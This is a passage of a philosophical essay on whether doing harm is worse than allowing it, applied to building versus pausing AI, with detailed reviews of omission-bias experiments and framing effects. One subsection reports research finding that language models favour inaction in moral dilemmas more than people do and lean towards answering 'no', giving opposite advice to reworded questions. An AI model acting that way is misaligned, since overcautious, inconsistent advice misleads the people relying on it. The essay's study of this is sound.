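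*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the blog Hands and Cities, objects that distinctions like this one do not matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. A patient loses as much through Shaw's choice as through Reed's. A patient who did not know whether she would be among the thousand or the five thousand might well want Reed to go ahead. A defender of the asymmetry has to answer that Reed would be using the thousand patients' lives without their permission, and that better odds for a patient picked at random are not permission. This answer will not convince people who reject Quinn's idea that we have a special say over our own bodies.

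Reed wants a disaster, but real companies that build AI hope that nobody will die, and people who favour a pause hope that the sick will live long enough for a cure. Reed and Shaw seem equally bad in large part because both are greedy, so that judgment does not apply to people whose motives are decent and differ from each other.

The pair also leaves out uncertainty. Reed and Shaw know that a thousand patients will die, but nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how many cures a pause would delay. Tooley remarks that people we fail to save may survive in some other way. This applies to a voluntary pause, because another company may find the treatment, but less well to an enforced pause that stops every company. But Tooley's point about probability can also favour developers, because a system may have only a small chance of killing people, unlike a dose of poison.

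The burden of avoiding the harm also differs. Shaw only has to type a code, whereas a company that wanted to prevent the deaths a pause would allow might have to spend years and billions of dollars on research that could fail. Avoiding the deaths that building might cause looks easier, because the company only has to refrain from building. Bennett thinks killing seems worse in large part because most of us can avoid it without giving anything up. That explanation fits an AI company less well, because it could lose its customers and its best researchers if it didn't build.

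Finally, Reed and Shaw face the same threat, while building AI and pausing it involve different threats. Tooley's principle compares starting a process with not stopping that same process. Applied to disease, it implies that a company that declines to cure a cancer acts as badly as one that causes the cancer from the same motive. The principle does not cover a comparison between declining to cure cancer and releasing a system that might kill everyone.

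### What equivalence would mean for the two verdicts

If the equivalence thesis is true, neither verdict on AI holds by default. Critics of building AI would need grounds other than the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm, such as the number of people at risk, the probability of disaster, or the absence of consent, and Andreessen would have to count the people AI might kill.

Even if doing and allowing harm are morally equivalent, it does not follow that building AI and pausing it are equally bad. Nor does equivalence commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results. Tooley points out that his principle follows from consequentialism but does not imply it. Bennett thinks people may give extra weight to their own interests and those of their families and friends, so he does not think we must give away everything we have to save strangers.

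But on Bennett's view, if a threat to my career excuses me from helping someone, it equally excuses me for preventing him from getting help, other things equal. So if a company is permitted to abandon a cure for a thousand people because finishing it would cost a billion dollars, it is also permitted to release a system that kills a thousand people when holding it back would cost as much, at least if the motives and probabilities are the same. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bennett is prepared to let his argument change his moral views, but he admits that a sufficiently intolerable conclusion would refute it.

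Someone who believes killing and letting die are equivalent can avoid this conclusion by judging letting die more strictly instead of judging killing more leniently. Rachels does this for famine in *Killing and Starving to Death*, arguing that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Applied to AI, his approach would not reduce developers' guilt if their systems killed people, but it would require a company that pauses to justify the deaths it foreseeably allows by pausing as seriously as if it had caused them.

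## Experiments on omission bias

Rachels thought that people who regard killing as worse than letting die are reacting to motives. Psychologists can test this by describing a harmful act and a harmful omission with the same motive and result. If Rachels is right, people should judge the two alike. In experiments since about 1990, many people have still judged the act more harshly, a pattern called omission bias. The word "bias" suggests a mistake, so some researchers prefer the term "omission effect".

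### The tennis player and the salad dressing

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who has reached a final against the champion Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing and Lendl orders it. In another, Lendl orders it on his own and John says nothing, although he knows a warning would stop Lendl. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins the match.

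The students saw the endings side by side and rated John's immorality in each on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven of the 57 (65%) thought his silence less bad than his recommendation, and one thought it worse. In a second story, a woman named Ellen sees an acquaintance cause a car accident and wants to protect him. Thirty-nine students thought it worse for her to lie to the police than to say nothing and let them blame the innocent driver, and nobody thought the reverse. The gaps between these students' ratings ranged from 1 point to 70 and averaged about 28.

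John's motives might still seem to differ between the endings, because a man who would keep quiet about the dressing might not be willing to recommend it. Spranca and colleagues therefore gave 36 students a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. John is then like Jones, who was ready to drown his cousin when the boy slipped. Thirty-three students said that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of them still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse.

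In a case built like Rachels's own, about 70% of those who saw the intentions as equal did not condemn the act more than the omission. This is good evidence that motives explain much of the difference, though evidently not all of it. Their share is hard to estimate because the second version also left out the result of the match and asked its questions differently.

Another possibility is that people exaggerate the importance of any action, good or bad. Spranca and colleagues tested this with a mechanic who sees a runaway train and can switch it to another track, with workmen at the end of both. Of 32 students, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men towards three than to leave it rolling towards three, and none thought it better. If people exaggerated the importance of good actions too, they should also have thought it better to switch the train from three men towards two than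 to leave it rolling towards two. But 10 students ranked the helpful switch higher and 9 ranked it lower, so students gave extra blame for acting much more consistently than they gave extra credit.

The students judged somebody else in these stories, but Spranca and colleagues also asked 48 people to imagine making a choice themselves, as a doctor, a patient or a public health official. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the only treatment had a 15% chance of causing it. In 13% of their comparisons, people rated doing nothing above the treatment, even though doing nothing was more dangerous. When the risks were reversed, they rated the more dangerous treatment above doing nothing only 2% of the time. Few people seem willing to accept a greater danger just to avoid acting, even though many blame another person more for a harmful act than for a harmful omission.

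### Vaccines that kill some children

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, measured how much danger people will tolerate from an act that prevents a greater danger. They told 53 students that a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent it completely but would kill some children through side effects. They then asked the students for the highest vaccine death rate a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Someone who only wanted fewer children to die would accept up to 9 in 10,000, but just 9% of the students gave an answer that high. Another 57% named a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine. The rest gave no usable answer.

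Ritov and Baron then asked the students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. This time, 47% accepted the maximum risk. Much of the reluctance was therefore about killing children who would otherwise have lived, not about giving an injection as such. Russell's image of roulette differs from Bostrom's image of surgery in the same way, since Russell's victims were in no danger until someone picked up the revolver and Bostrom's patient is already dying.

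Some students objected to forcing parents to vaccinate, but a second experiment suggests that compulsion was not the main problem. Ritov and Baron asked 28 students about vaccinating a child of their own and about supporting a law that required vaccination for everyone. Four students misunderstood the task. The others accepted about the same risk from the vaccine in both cases, on average a little over half the risk of the disease. The table gives their average answers to some versions of the question, in deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children. In every version, the flu kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children.

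| Version | Own child | Law for all children |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the vaccine kill some children | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only 1% of children are vulnerable to the vaccine, and nobody can tell which | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical that explains the vulnerability | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The students were more tolerant of a child's death when the vaccine had failed to prevent it than when the vaccine had caused it. They were less tolerant when told that a few children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, even though no one could tell which children these were, so the information changed neither the overall risk nor what a parent could do. Being told that a few children were especially vulnerable to the flu made no significant difference.

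In another experiment, 40 students named the flu death rate at which they would start to vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584. Ritov and Baron call this "an immense omission bias", but a single student who wrote 100,000, meaning that nothing would persuade her, would have raised the average by 2,500. The answers in the table are a better guide because the students had to choose from a scale that stopped at 10.

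The participants were students making decisions about imaginary children. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed people about real decisions on whooping cough vaccine and received 103 replies. Later researchers have cited the survey as evidence that omission bias affects real parents. But the people surveyed subscribed to a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, so they may have had stronger views on it than most parents.

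Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argue that nobody has shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that the measures in earlier studies could have wrongly made a majority look reluctant. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults what they would do if the vaccine and the disease were equally dangerous. A general preference for inaction should have led most of them to refuse, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. Their choices depended more on which outcome they expected to regret. Some expected to regret a death from the vaccine more, and others a death from the disease.

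This is a serious objection to the idea that most people would rather let a child die of a disease than risk killing the child with a vaccine. It is a weaker objection to Ritov and Baron's conclusion, because they thought that only a substantial minority were biased and that a minority was enough to affect public policy. The objection doesn't apply to the tennis story, because neither fear of vaccines nor skill with probabilities can explain why people think John worse for recommending the dressing.

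### A replication and a meta-analysis

Critics of the early studies also suspected that people distinguish acts from omissions only when they see the two side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the stories about John and Ellen with 313 Americans online, but showed each person only one ending of each story. Participants still judged John more immoral if they read that he recommended the dressing than if they read that he kept quiet. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations for John and 0.47 for Ellen. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) Participants also awarded the victims more compensation for acts than for omissions.

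The effect therefore doesn't depend on a direct comparison. But Spranca and colleagues had shown the endings together because they expected that people who saw only one would assume a more harmful intention behind an act than behind an omission, and Jamison and colleagues found that they did. For Ellen, the difference in perceived intention was 0.58 standard deviations, larger than the difference in immorality. The replication thus answers one criticism but makes it harder to rule out Rachels's suggestion that people are reacting to motives.

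Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 measurements of the effect from 21 samples. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives a convenient answer. The average effect was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The statistic g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If ratings of immorality had a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.45 would mean that people rated the act 9 points worse than the omission on average.

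If ratings follow a bell curve, this value of g means that a randomly chosen person who judged the act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person who judged the omission about 62% of the time (confidence interval about 54% to 71%). With no omission bias, the figure would be 50%. The tendency is real but moderate, so someone who knew only whether a harm came from an act or an omission would often wrongly guess how severely a particular person would judge it.

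Yeung and colleagues found stronger effects for morality and blame than for decisions, as one would expect from the contrast between the tennis story and the brain infection. Some of their tests showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers or journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. The estimate is not very stable, however. In an earlier summary of the project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung had reported an effect of 0.80, or 0.74 with a different statistical model, from the same number of samples and articles.

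Tahamata and Tseng (2025) describe omission bias in a set of stories that Young and colleagues designed to study harmful intentions and outcomes. Earlier researchers who used the stories had never reported a difference between acts and omissions. This evidence is useful because Young and colleagues wrote the stories for another purpose and had no reason to exaggerate the difference.

### Why people judge acts more harshly

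Many participants say that a person causes harm by acting but not by failing to act. Of 26 students who judged John's recommendation more harshly than his silence and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that he played a larger causal role when he spoke and that this justified their verdict. One student wrote that when John keeps quiet about the dressing, "he just lets it grow". Cushman and Young (2011) also trace the moral difference to nonmoral judgments, such as those about causation.

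People seem to decide whether someone caused a harm partly by asking whether it would have happened without that person. In another story from Spranca and colleagues, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In the other, his body is blocking the antenna and he stays where he is. He does nothing in either version, but 14 of 27 people thought his inaction was worse when his body was blocking the antenna. Those 14 were relying on something like the test that Howard-Snyder rejected with the case of Franz.

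Bennett's count of alternatives had much less influence. Spranca and colleagues questioned 20 people who distinguished morally between the endings of such stories, and at most one thought the number of available ways to bring about the harm mattered. If people who condemn acts more harshly than omissions agree with Bennett that this number is morally trivial, they are probably responding to some other difference between the two.

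Causal judgments may in turn depend on rules. Suppose two people each take one of the last two pens from a cup, and only one of them breaks a rule by doing so. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) explain in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* that people tend to say the rule-breaker caused the shortage, although both took a pen. So a person who says that John caused the stomach ache when he spoke, but not when he stayed silent, may already have decided that speaking was wrong.

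Perceived intention also explains some of the difference. Kordes-de Vaal (1996) suggests in *Intention and the omission bias* that people see omissions as "nondecisions", as if nobody had chosen them. This fits the results of Jamison and colleagues, whose participants thought John and Ellen had meant less harm when they kept quiet. Perceived intention cannot be the full explanation, though, because ten students thought John's recommendation was worse than his silence even after agreeing that his intentions were the same in both cases.

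Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, doubt that people have a basic tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Social rules forbid acts far more often than they require them. John breaks a familiar rule if he tricks Lendl into eating the pepper, but it is unclear whether any rule requires him to warn Lendl about the salad. Earlier researchers had therefore compared a serious breach with a lesser one. When Willemsen and Reuter used acts and omissions that broke equivalent rules, the difference disappeared, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm.

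For example, suppose one caretaker switches off a pump he has orders never to switch off, and another leaves off a pump he has orders to switch on every evening. If both want the cellar to flood, it would be odd to blame the first more. But people would still reach different verdicts about John in everyday life, where the rules are not equivalent. Willemsen and Reuter offer a good explanation of the effect more than a reason to think it doesn't occur.

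If rules matter this much, people should blame omissions more when it was someone's job to act, and there is some evidence that they do. Yeung and colleagues found signs that role responsibility changes the effect, although they had too few studies to be confident. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier experiment they ran with Hodes, in which people preferred acts to omissions when the decision maker held a position of responsibility. In *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions* (1996), Haidt and Baron varied whether the person who did or allowed a harm was the victim's friend or a stranger, and whether that person was the victim's superior or equal. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) cite their results as evidence that people judge the same behaviour differently depending on what they expect of someone in the person's role.

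According to Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, people usually associate more regret with a bad result if it came from action than from inaction. But when things have already gone badly and a change seems called for, this pattern weakens or even reverses.

Handfield and colleagues suggest that societies have more rules against acts than against omissions because rules against acts are easier to enforce. When one person drops litter on a beach, everybody nearby could pick it up, so it is cheaper to fine the person who dropped it than everyone who left it there. They tested the idea in games played for money, with 580 players in total. In one version, a player could gain money by pressing a red button that cost a victim three times as much, and two other players could pay to undo the loss. A bystander then proposed fines, which the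 victim could accept or refuse.

In another version, two players had to press red buttons to cause the loss and only one could undo it, so it was more efficient to fine the player who failed to help. Bystanders still tended to punish the players who had pressed the buttons. The number of culprits changed their choices only a little, which suggests that efficiency is at most a small part of what people consider when punishing, even if it helps explain how the rules arose. But bystanders also punished many omissions, especially if they thought it was as fair to punish omissions as acts.

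### Choosing omissions to avoid blame

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, separate two questions that the earlier studies had treated as one: why people blame others less for omissions, and why people choose omissions themselves. They think people choose omissions because they expect to be blamed less for them. In their online game, an owner had a dollar, and another player could take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker instead let a 15-second timer run out, the taker received 85 cents and the owner got nothing. Both players then had less than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

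Even so, 28% of takers let the timer run out, and 51% did when a third player could fine them. In a second experiment, which added the option of an equal split, the possibility of a fine raised the share from 21% to 49%. Letting the timer run out did lead to smaller fines in the first experiment, averaging 14 cents compared with 21 cents for taking 90 cents. But when takers had to choose the 85-cent outcome deliberately, third players fined them more for it than for taking 90 cents.

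These results are hard to explain if people choose omissions only through muddled thinking, because there is no obvious reason why the threat of a fine would make them more muddled. But DeScioli and colleagues assume that onlookers blame omissions less, and do not explain why. The timer may also have made it harder to tell a selfish player from a slow one. If so, the onlookers were partly reacting to doubt about the player's intention.

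The owners, who had lost the money, were less forgiving than the onlookers. On average, they thought it about as wrong to let the timer run out as to take 90 cents. The essay on Hands and Cities objects that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not matter in the right way to victims, and the owners' judgments seem to fit that objection, though this is a small case.

### Omission bias in language models

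*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the moral judgments of language models with those of people, because people now ask chatbots for moral advice. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than the human participants.

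A second study, with 474 people, found the same result. It also found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice about the same dilemma if someone reworded the question. The human participants did not have this bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't either, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. A chatbot with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether governments should pause AI and when asked whether they should let it continue.

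Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning. If so, the results may not apply to current models, because GPT-4o is several generations old and companies change their fine-tuning from one model to the next.

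### Developers, regulators and voters

None of these experiments asked people about pausing AI, so anyone predicting how people would judge a pause has to extrapolate from scenarios about vaccines and salad dressing. They also have to specify which omission they mean, because a developer, a regulator and a voter can fail to do different things.

Omission bias predicts that people will blame a developer more for deaths its system causes than for deaths it could have prevented with a system it never built. Product liability in the United States has followed the same pattern. Ritov and Baron point out that manufacturers were liable for harm from the vaccines they sold, but not for deciding not to make one. In 1987 the only American manufacturer of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of its price to cover claims. A developer that cared mainly about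 avoiding blame would therefore have a reason to pause voluntarily. Few have done so, which suggests that they care more about other things, such as keeping up with competitors.

The difference in blame may be smaller for AI than for poisoning, because any deaths would probably be an indirect result of the company's work. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment about an official who wants to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. The effect on the man is the same, but on average people thought it worse to lower his score. Royzman and Baron, who ran the original experiment, also found that omission bias is weaker when the harm is indirect.

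Once a developer has released a system, leaving it running is an omission. Withdrawing it is an act that may hurt the people who rely on it. Omission bias, which favours caution before release, could then make a company slow to withdraw a system that turns out to be dangerous.

What counts as an omission by a regulator depends on the law. If developers may build without permission, the regulator's omission is to let them continue. A ban would then resemble the vaccine, since it would prevent some deaths but lead to others. A regulator who reasoned like the students would hesitate to impose it even if it prevented more deaths than it led to. The hesitation should be milder than in the basic vaccine case, because patients who missed a cure would die of their disease, not of the ban, much as some children died of flu when the vaccine failed. If developers need a licence, the omission is to leave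 their applications unanswered, so the same regulator might be too strict instead of too permissive.

Role responsibility could reduce or reverse either tendency. People expect a safety regulator to prevent disasters, so they may blame it for a catastrophe it failed to stop almost as much as they blame the company, or even more. They would be less likely to blame it for the lack of a cure unless they also thought promoting medical research was part of its job.

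Omission bias affects voters' judgments of companies differently from their votes. It should make them angrier with a company whose system kills people than with one that never develops a cure, which favours restrictions on AI. But voting for a ban is also an act that may lead to deaths, and a voter can avoid it by staying at home. Yeung and colleagues found stronger effects for blame than for decisions, so anger at developers may well outweigh reluctance to restrict them. The poll in which most Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with people simply believing that AI is dangerous. Voters who stay at home also have little reason to fear blame, because nobody can punish millions of people for not voting.

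## Whether the experiments discredit the intuitions

Many people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, but the experiments that measured this tendency do not show that it is a mistake. To reach that conclusion, a critic needs a debunking argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A particular psychological process produces the intuition that doing harm is worse than allowing it.
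2. That process does not track the moral truth.
3. An intuition gives no support to a moral claim if the process that produced it does not track the moral truth.

The intuition therefore does not support the asymmetry. Defenders of the asymmetry would then lose much of their evidence, because Quinn, Kamm and Woollard all test their theories against intuitions about particular cases.

The best version of the argument traces the intuition to our dislike of losses. In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, Horowitz (1998) argues that prospect theory, a psychological theory of decision-making, can explain our reactions to a thought experiment that seems to support the asymmetry. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong generalized the argument in 2008. His "master argument", as Colombo (2018) explains in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, is that moral intuitions vary with how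 a case is described, so they come from an unreliable process and cannot justify anything on their own.

### The disease problem

Horowitz relied on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine that a disease was going to kill 600 people. One group read that a first programme would save 200 of them, while a second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of this group chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although it was the same programme, with 200 survivors.

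According to prospect theory, people value an outcome by comparing it with a baseline, and each additional life gained or lost makes less difference to them than the one before. Suppose the size of a gain or loss, as people feel it, grows with the square root of the number of lives. If the baseline is that everyone dies, saving 200 people for certain is worth the square root of 200, or about 14. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of the square root of 600, or about 8, so the certain option looks better. If the baseline is that everyone lives, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of about 16, so the gamble looks better.

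Prospect theorists also think that a loss matters more to people than a gain of the same size. For example, people asked to put a price on a knee wanted more money for losing one than for not regaining one they had already lost.

Horowitz used this to explain a pair of cases from Quinn. In both, you are on your way to save five people who will otherwise die. In the first, going to them means leaving someone else to die elsewhere. In the second, it means driving over a man who is trapped on the road. Most people would go to the five in the first case but not in the second. Horowitz's explanation is that our baseline has the trapped man living and the five dying, so we see his death as a loss but theirs as only a missed gain. If she is right, we are reacting to the difference between losses and missed gains, not between killing and letting die. The disease problem suggests that wording can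 change whether we see an outcome as a loss or a missed gain, which makes this reaction look like a poor guide to morality.

### How much wording matters

Wording does affect moral judgments, though usually much less than it did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments involving 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.22.

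These numbers are easier to interpret when converted into a choice between two options. An effect of 0.50 would mean that about 61% of people choose an option under one wording and 39% under the other. An effect of 0.22 would mean about 55% and 45%. The original result of 72% and 22% corresponds to an effect of about 1.2. These are net differences, in which people who shift in opposite directions cancel each other out, so wording may influence more people than these figures show.

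McDonald and colleagues compared descriptions of lives saved with descriptions of lives lost, so their estimate doesn't measure how differently people treat acts and omissions. About 85% of their measurements came from the disease problem or a variation on it. An experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill, which Colombo (2024) describes in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, is closer to the present question. Participants considered whether to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. They agreed more strongly with turning it when the options mentioned saving people than when the options mentioned killing them, but on the whole they thought it permissible with either wording.

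An intuition can be somewhat unreliable and still count as evidence. You can still use a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavier on carpet to distinguish an adult from a child. If wording changes the answers of ten or twenty people in a hundred, it cannot explain a judgment that nearly everyone makes, such as that you may not drive over the trapped man, but it could easily explain a small majority in a close case.

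Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, needs only a weaker conclusion. He and his colleagues think that people need to support their moral judgments with argument, though they do not deny that such judgments can be justified. They also think that less unreliability is enough to require this support when a mistake would do great harm. By that standard, nobody should rely on intuition alone to decide whether to pause AI.

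### Whether people are reacting to losses

Kamm challenges Horowitz's explanation with a case in which everyone starts out healthy, so any death would be a loss. In a few hours, a plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town and kill everyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five people to hospital to get some, but you will arrive too late unless you drive over a person who is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to kill the one to save the five.

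Horowitz could reply that the five are as good as dead because the snakes are coming, so the baseline for them is death. But the 600 people in the disease problem were in the same position, and Kahneman and Tversky thought a change in wording was enough to make their survival the baseline. If a theorist can set the baseline at death whenever we find it acceptable to let someone die, and at life whenever we don't, then loss aversion doesn't explain our verdicts, because it would fit any verdict.

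The story about the tennis players supports the same conclusion. Lendl goes from good health to a stomach ache whether John recommends the salad dressing or keeps quiet about it. The baseline and the loss are the same in both cases, yet many students thought the recommendation was worse. Loss aversion may contribute to our reactions in Quinn's cases, but it cannot be the only source of the intuition.

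A critic could instead try to debunk the intuition by challenging the causal judgments to which Cushman and Young trace it. She could point out that most theories of causation count John's silence as a cause of the stomach ache, so students who thought otherwise were mistaken. But the students may only have meant that John's silence contributed in a different way from his recommendation, which is true. And how someone contributed to a harm, unlike the wording of a question, could well matter morally.

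Colombo suggested in 2018 that Horowitz has the explanation backwards. When people read that 400 will die, they think of the programme as doing harm and take risks to avoid it. When they read that 200 will be saved, they think of it as doing good while allowing some harm. His explanation fits the results of the disease problem as well as prospect theory does, but it is less convincing. Someone who picks a vaccination programme is unlikely to think that she has killed the people it failed to protect. People are also averse to losing a knee even when they aren't told how they would lose it.

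Kamm thinks that anyone who chooses either programme allows deaths, however the programmes are worded. She holds that the right baseline is what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, except where a second cause would have produced the same harm. Without intervention, all 600 people would have died, so the person choosing merely fails to save some of them. Colombo objects that Kamm has assumed an account of the distinction, when our intuitions were supposed to be the evidence for one.

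Kamm can answer this objection. A defender of the asymmetry can develop an account from clear cases, where wording makes little difference, and then use it to correct intuitions about unclear ones. In the same way, we learn from ordinary experience that sticks are rigid, so we don't trust our eyes when a stick appears to bend in water.

Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, likewise argues that Horowitz misunderstands the role of reflection in moral thinking. People can examine their intuitions, not just record them. Someone who learns about prospect theory can ask herself whether a loss is really worse than a missed gain, and whether she would still refuse to drive over the trapped man if it were not. If she would still refuse, she has better reason to trust her judgment than before.

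### Whether the tendency is a mistake

A psychologist who correctly identified the source of the intuition would still have to show that the intuition does not track the moral truth. This is easy in the disease problem because both descriptions are true of the same programme. Anyone who accepts the programme under one description and rejects it under the other has made a mistake, whatever the correct moral theory is.

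Acts and omissions are different things, not two descriptions of the same thing, so people who judge them differently are mistaken only if the difference does not matter. Defenders and critics of the asymmetry disagree about whether it matters, so calling this pattern of judgment a bias assumes that the asymmetry is false. We would call a judge biased for giving longer sentences for murder than for manslaughter only if we already thought the two equally bad.

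Some instances of omission bias look like errors even to someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose a father refuses a vaccine for his daughter because it might kill her, although the disease is more likely to. She bears both risks, and vaccinating her would not sacrifice her for anyone else, so Quinn's argument that people have a special say over their own bodies gives the father little reason to prefer the greater danger. The argument does give an AI developer a strong reason not to endanger strangers who have not agreed to the risk, even if developing AI would save others.

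Critics who reject the asymmetry because intuitions are unreliable should apply that standard to their own views. Consequentialists have to decide how to weigh certain deaths against uncertain ones, and people could not do this consistently in the disease problem. Petrinovich and O'Neill's participants were also more willing to turn the trolley, as most consequentialists would recommend, when the question was worded in terms of saving people. Rachels relies on intuition too, since his argument fails if we do not share his reaction to Smith and Jones.

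A consequentialist who relies on general principles instead of intuitions about cases is still relying on intuition. She accepts a principle such as "everybody's life matters equally" because it seems right to her, and it might seem less right in different words. The same applies to Woollard's premise that our bodies belong to us. If intuitions in general are suspect, both sides have less evidence than they thought, so the debunking argument does not favour the equivalence thesis.

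### The distinction as a rule of thumb

In her 2024 paper, Colombo argues that the distinction is a heuristic. People who do harm usually intend it, break a social rule or make a bad result much more likely, while people who allow harm usually do not. The labels "doing" and "allowing" therefore help us judge quickly and fairly accurately in ordinary cases, although Colombo thinks the difference itself has no moral importance. In this respect she is closer to Tooley, who also thought killing was usually worse than letting die because of features that tend to accompany it.

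Colombo adapts a model of causation by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock to explain how people choose between the labels. In this model, every variable in a story has a default value, the one we would normally expect, and a deviant value. Suppose Alice poisons a man's drink, and his bodyguard has an antidote but does not give it to him. Let A be 1 if Alice poisons the drink, B be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if the man dies. He dies if A is 1 and B is 0. The default value of each variable is 0, since we do not normally expect poisonings, antidotes or sudden deaths.

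To classify a person's conduct, we set it to its default, leave everything else as it actually was, and check whether the outcome also takes its default value. If Alice had not poisoned the drink, the man would have lived, so she did harm. The bodyguard's conduct was already at its default and the man still died, so the bodyguard allowed harm.

What we call doing therefore depends on our expectations about what usually happens and what people ought to do. Colombo thinks people can reasonably disagree when a case is unfamiliar, when its description leaves out important details, or when it brings social norms into conflict.

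Colombo does not discuss AI, but a government ban on AI development has all three features. Hardly anyone has experience of banning a technology because of what its successors might do. It is unclear from the word "pause" how long the ban would last or what it would cover. And a government's duty to protect the public would conflict with the norm that people should not obstruct a rescue.

Under her model, these uncertainties could lead people to describe the same ban in opposite ways. Suppose a patient will be cured without a ban and die with one. A person who expects AI to cure the disease treats survival as the default. The patient would survive without the ban, so the ban counts as doing harm. A person who expects people with this disease to die treats death as the default. Without the ban, the outcome would differ from that default, so the ban counts as allowing harm. When Barnett compared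 a pause to threatening a surgeon, and his opponent compared it to making a scientist retire, they may have disagreed mostly about how confidently the sick can expect a cure.

A developer's choices are more familiar to us than bans are. We know how to judge a company whose boiler explodes and kills its customers, and a company that decides not to make a safer boiler. AI development is stranger than boiler-making because the harm may be improbable, come years later, or come through a system that acts by itself. We should therefore trust our intuitions about AI developers less than our intuitions about poisoners, but more than our intuitions about bans.

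Colombo's model, however, implies that a company can release a dangerous system and merely allow the deaths that result. This follows if companies release such systems so often that everybody expects it, because releasing one is then the default. Blair raised a similar problem for Woollard with the missing brake cables, but here the company has actually released something. The model may correctly predict how people will talk once they are used to an industry, but it is wrong about what the company has done.

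### Judging first and classifying afterwards

People may also decide whether someone acted wrongly before they decide whether he did harm or allowed it. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong reported evidence of this in 2008. Knobe describes one of their experiments in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*. An unconscious homeless man is on a respirator and cannot live more than two weeks. A doctor disconnects him, and he dies. Participants who read that the doctor wanted him to die with dignity tended to say that the doctor allowed his life to end. Those who read that the doctor thought he was a "bum" wasting valuable time tended to say that the doctor ended his life.

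The doctor did the same thing in both versions, and in both he hoped the man would die. Even among participants who read about the kinder doctor, those who thought euthanasia was wrong were less inclined to say he had allowed the death. In *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?*, Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) studied 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople. They also concluded that moral considerations affect how people describe doctors' conduct at the end of life.

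Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, found something similar in barrier cases, which they call enabling harm. Participants deciding how much compensation someone owed for enabling harm treated it more like doing harm if the person was to blame and more like allowing harm if the person was innocent. An enforced pause is a barrier case, so people who think a ban is reckless will presumably treat it more like killing than people who think it is prudent will.

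The reasoning behind both verdicts on AI could therefore be circular. An opponent of a ban may call it killing because she already thinks it is wrong, and then argue that it is wrong because killing is so hard to justify. A supporter who already thinks the ban is justified may for that reason say it merely allows some deaths, and then argue that this makes it easy to justify.

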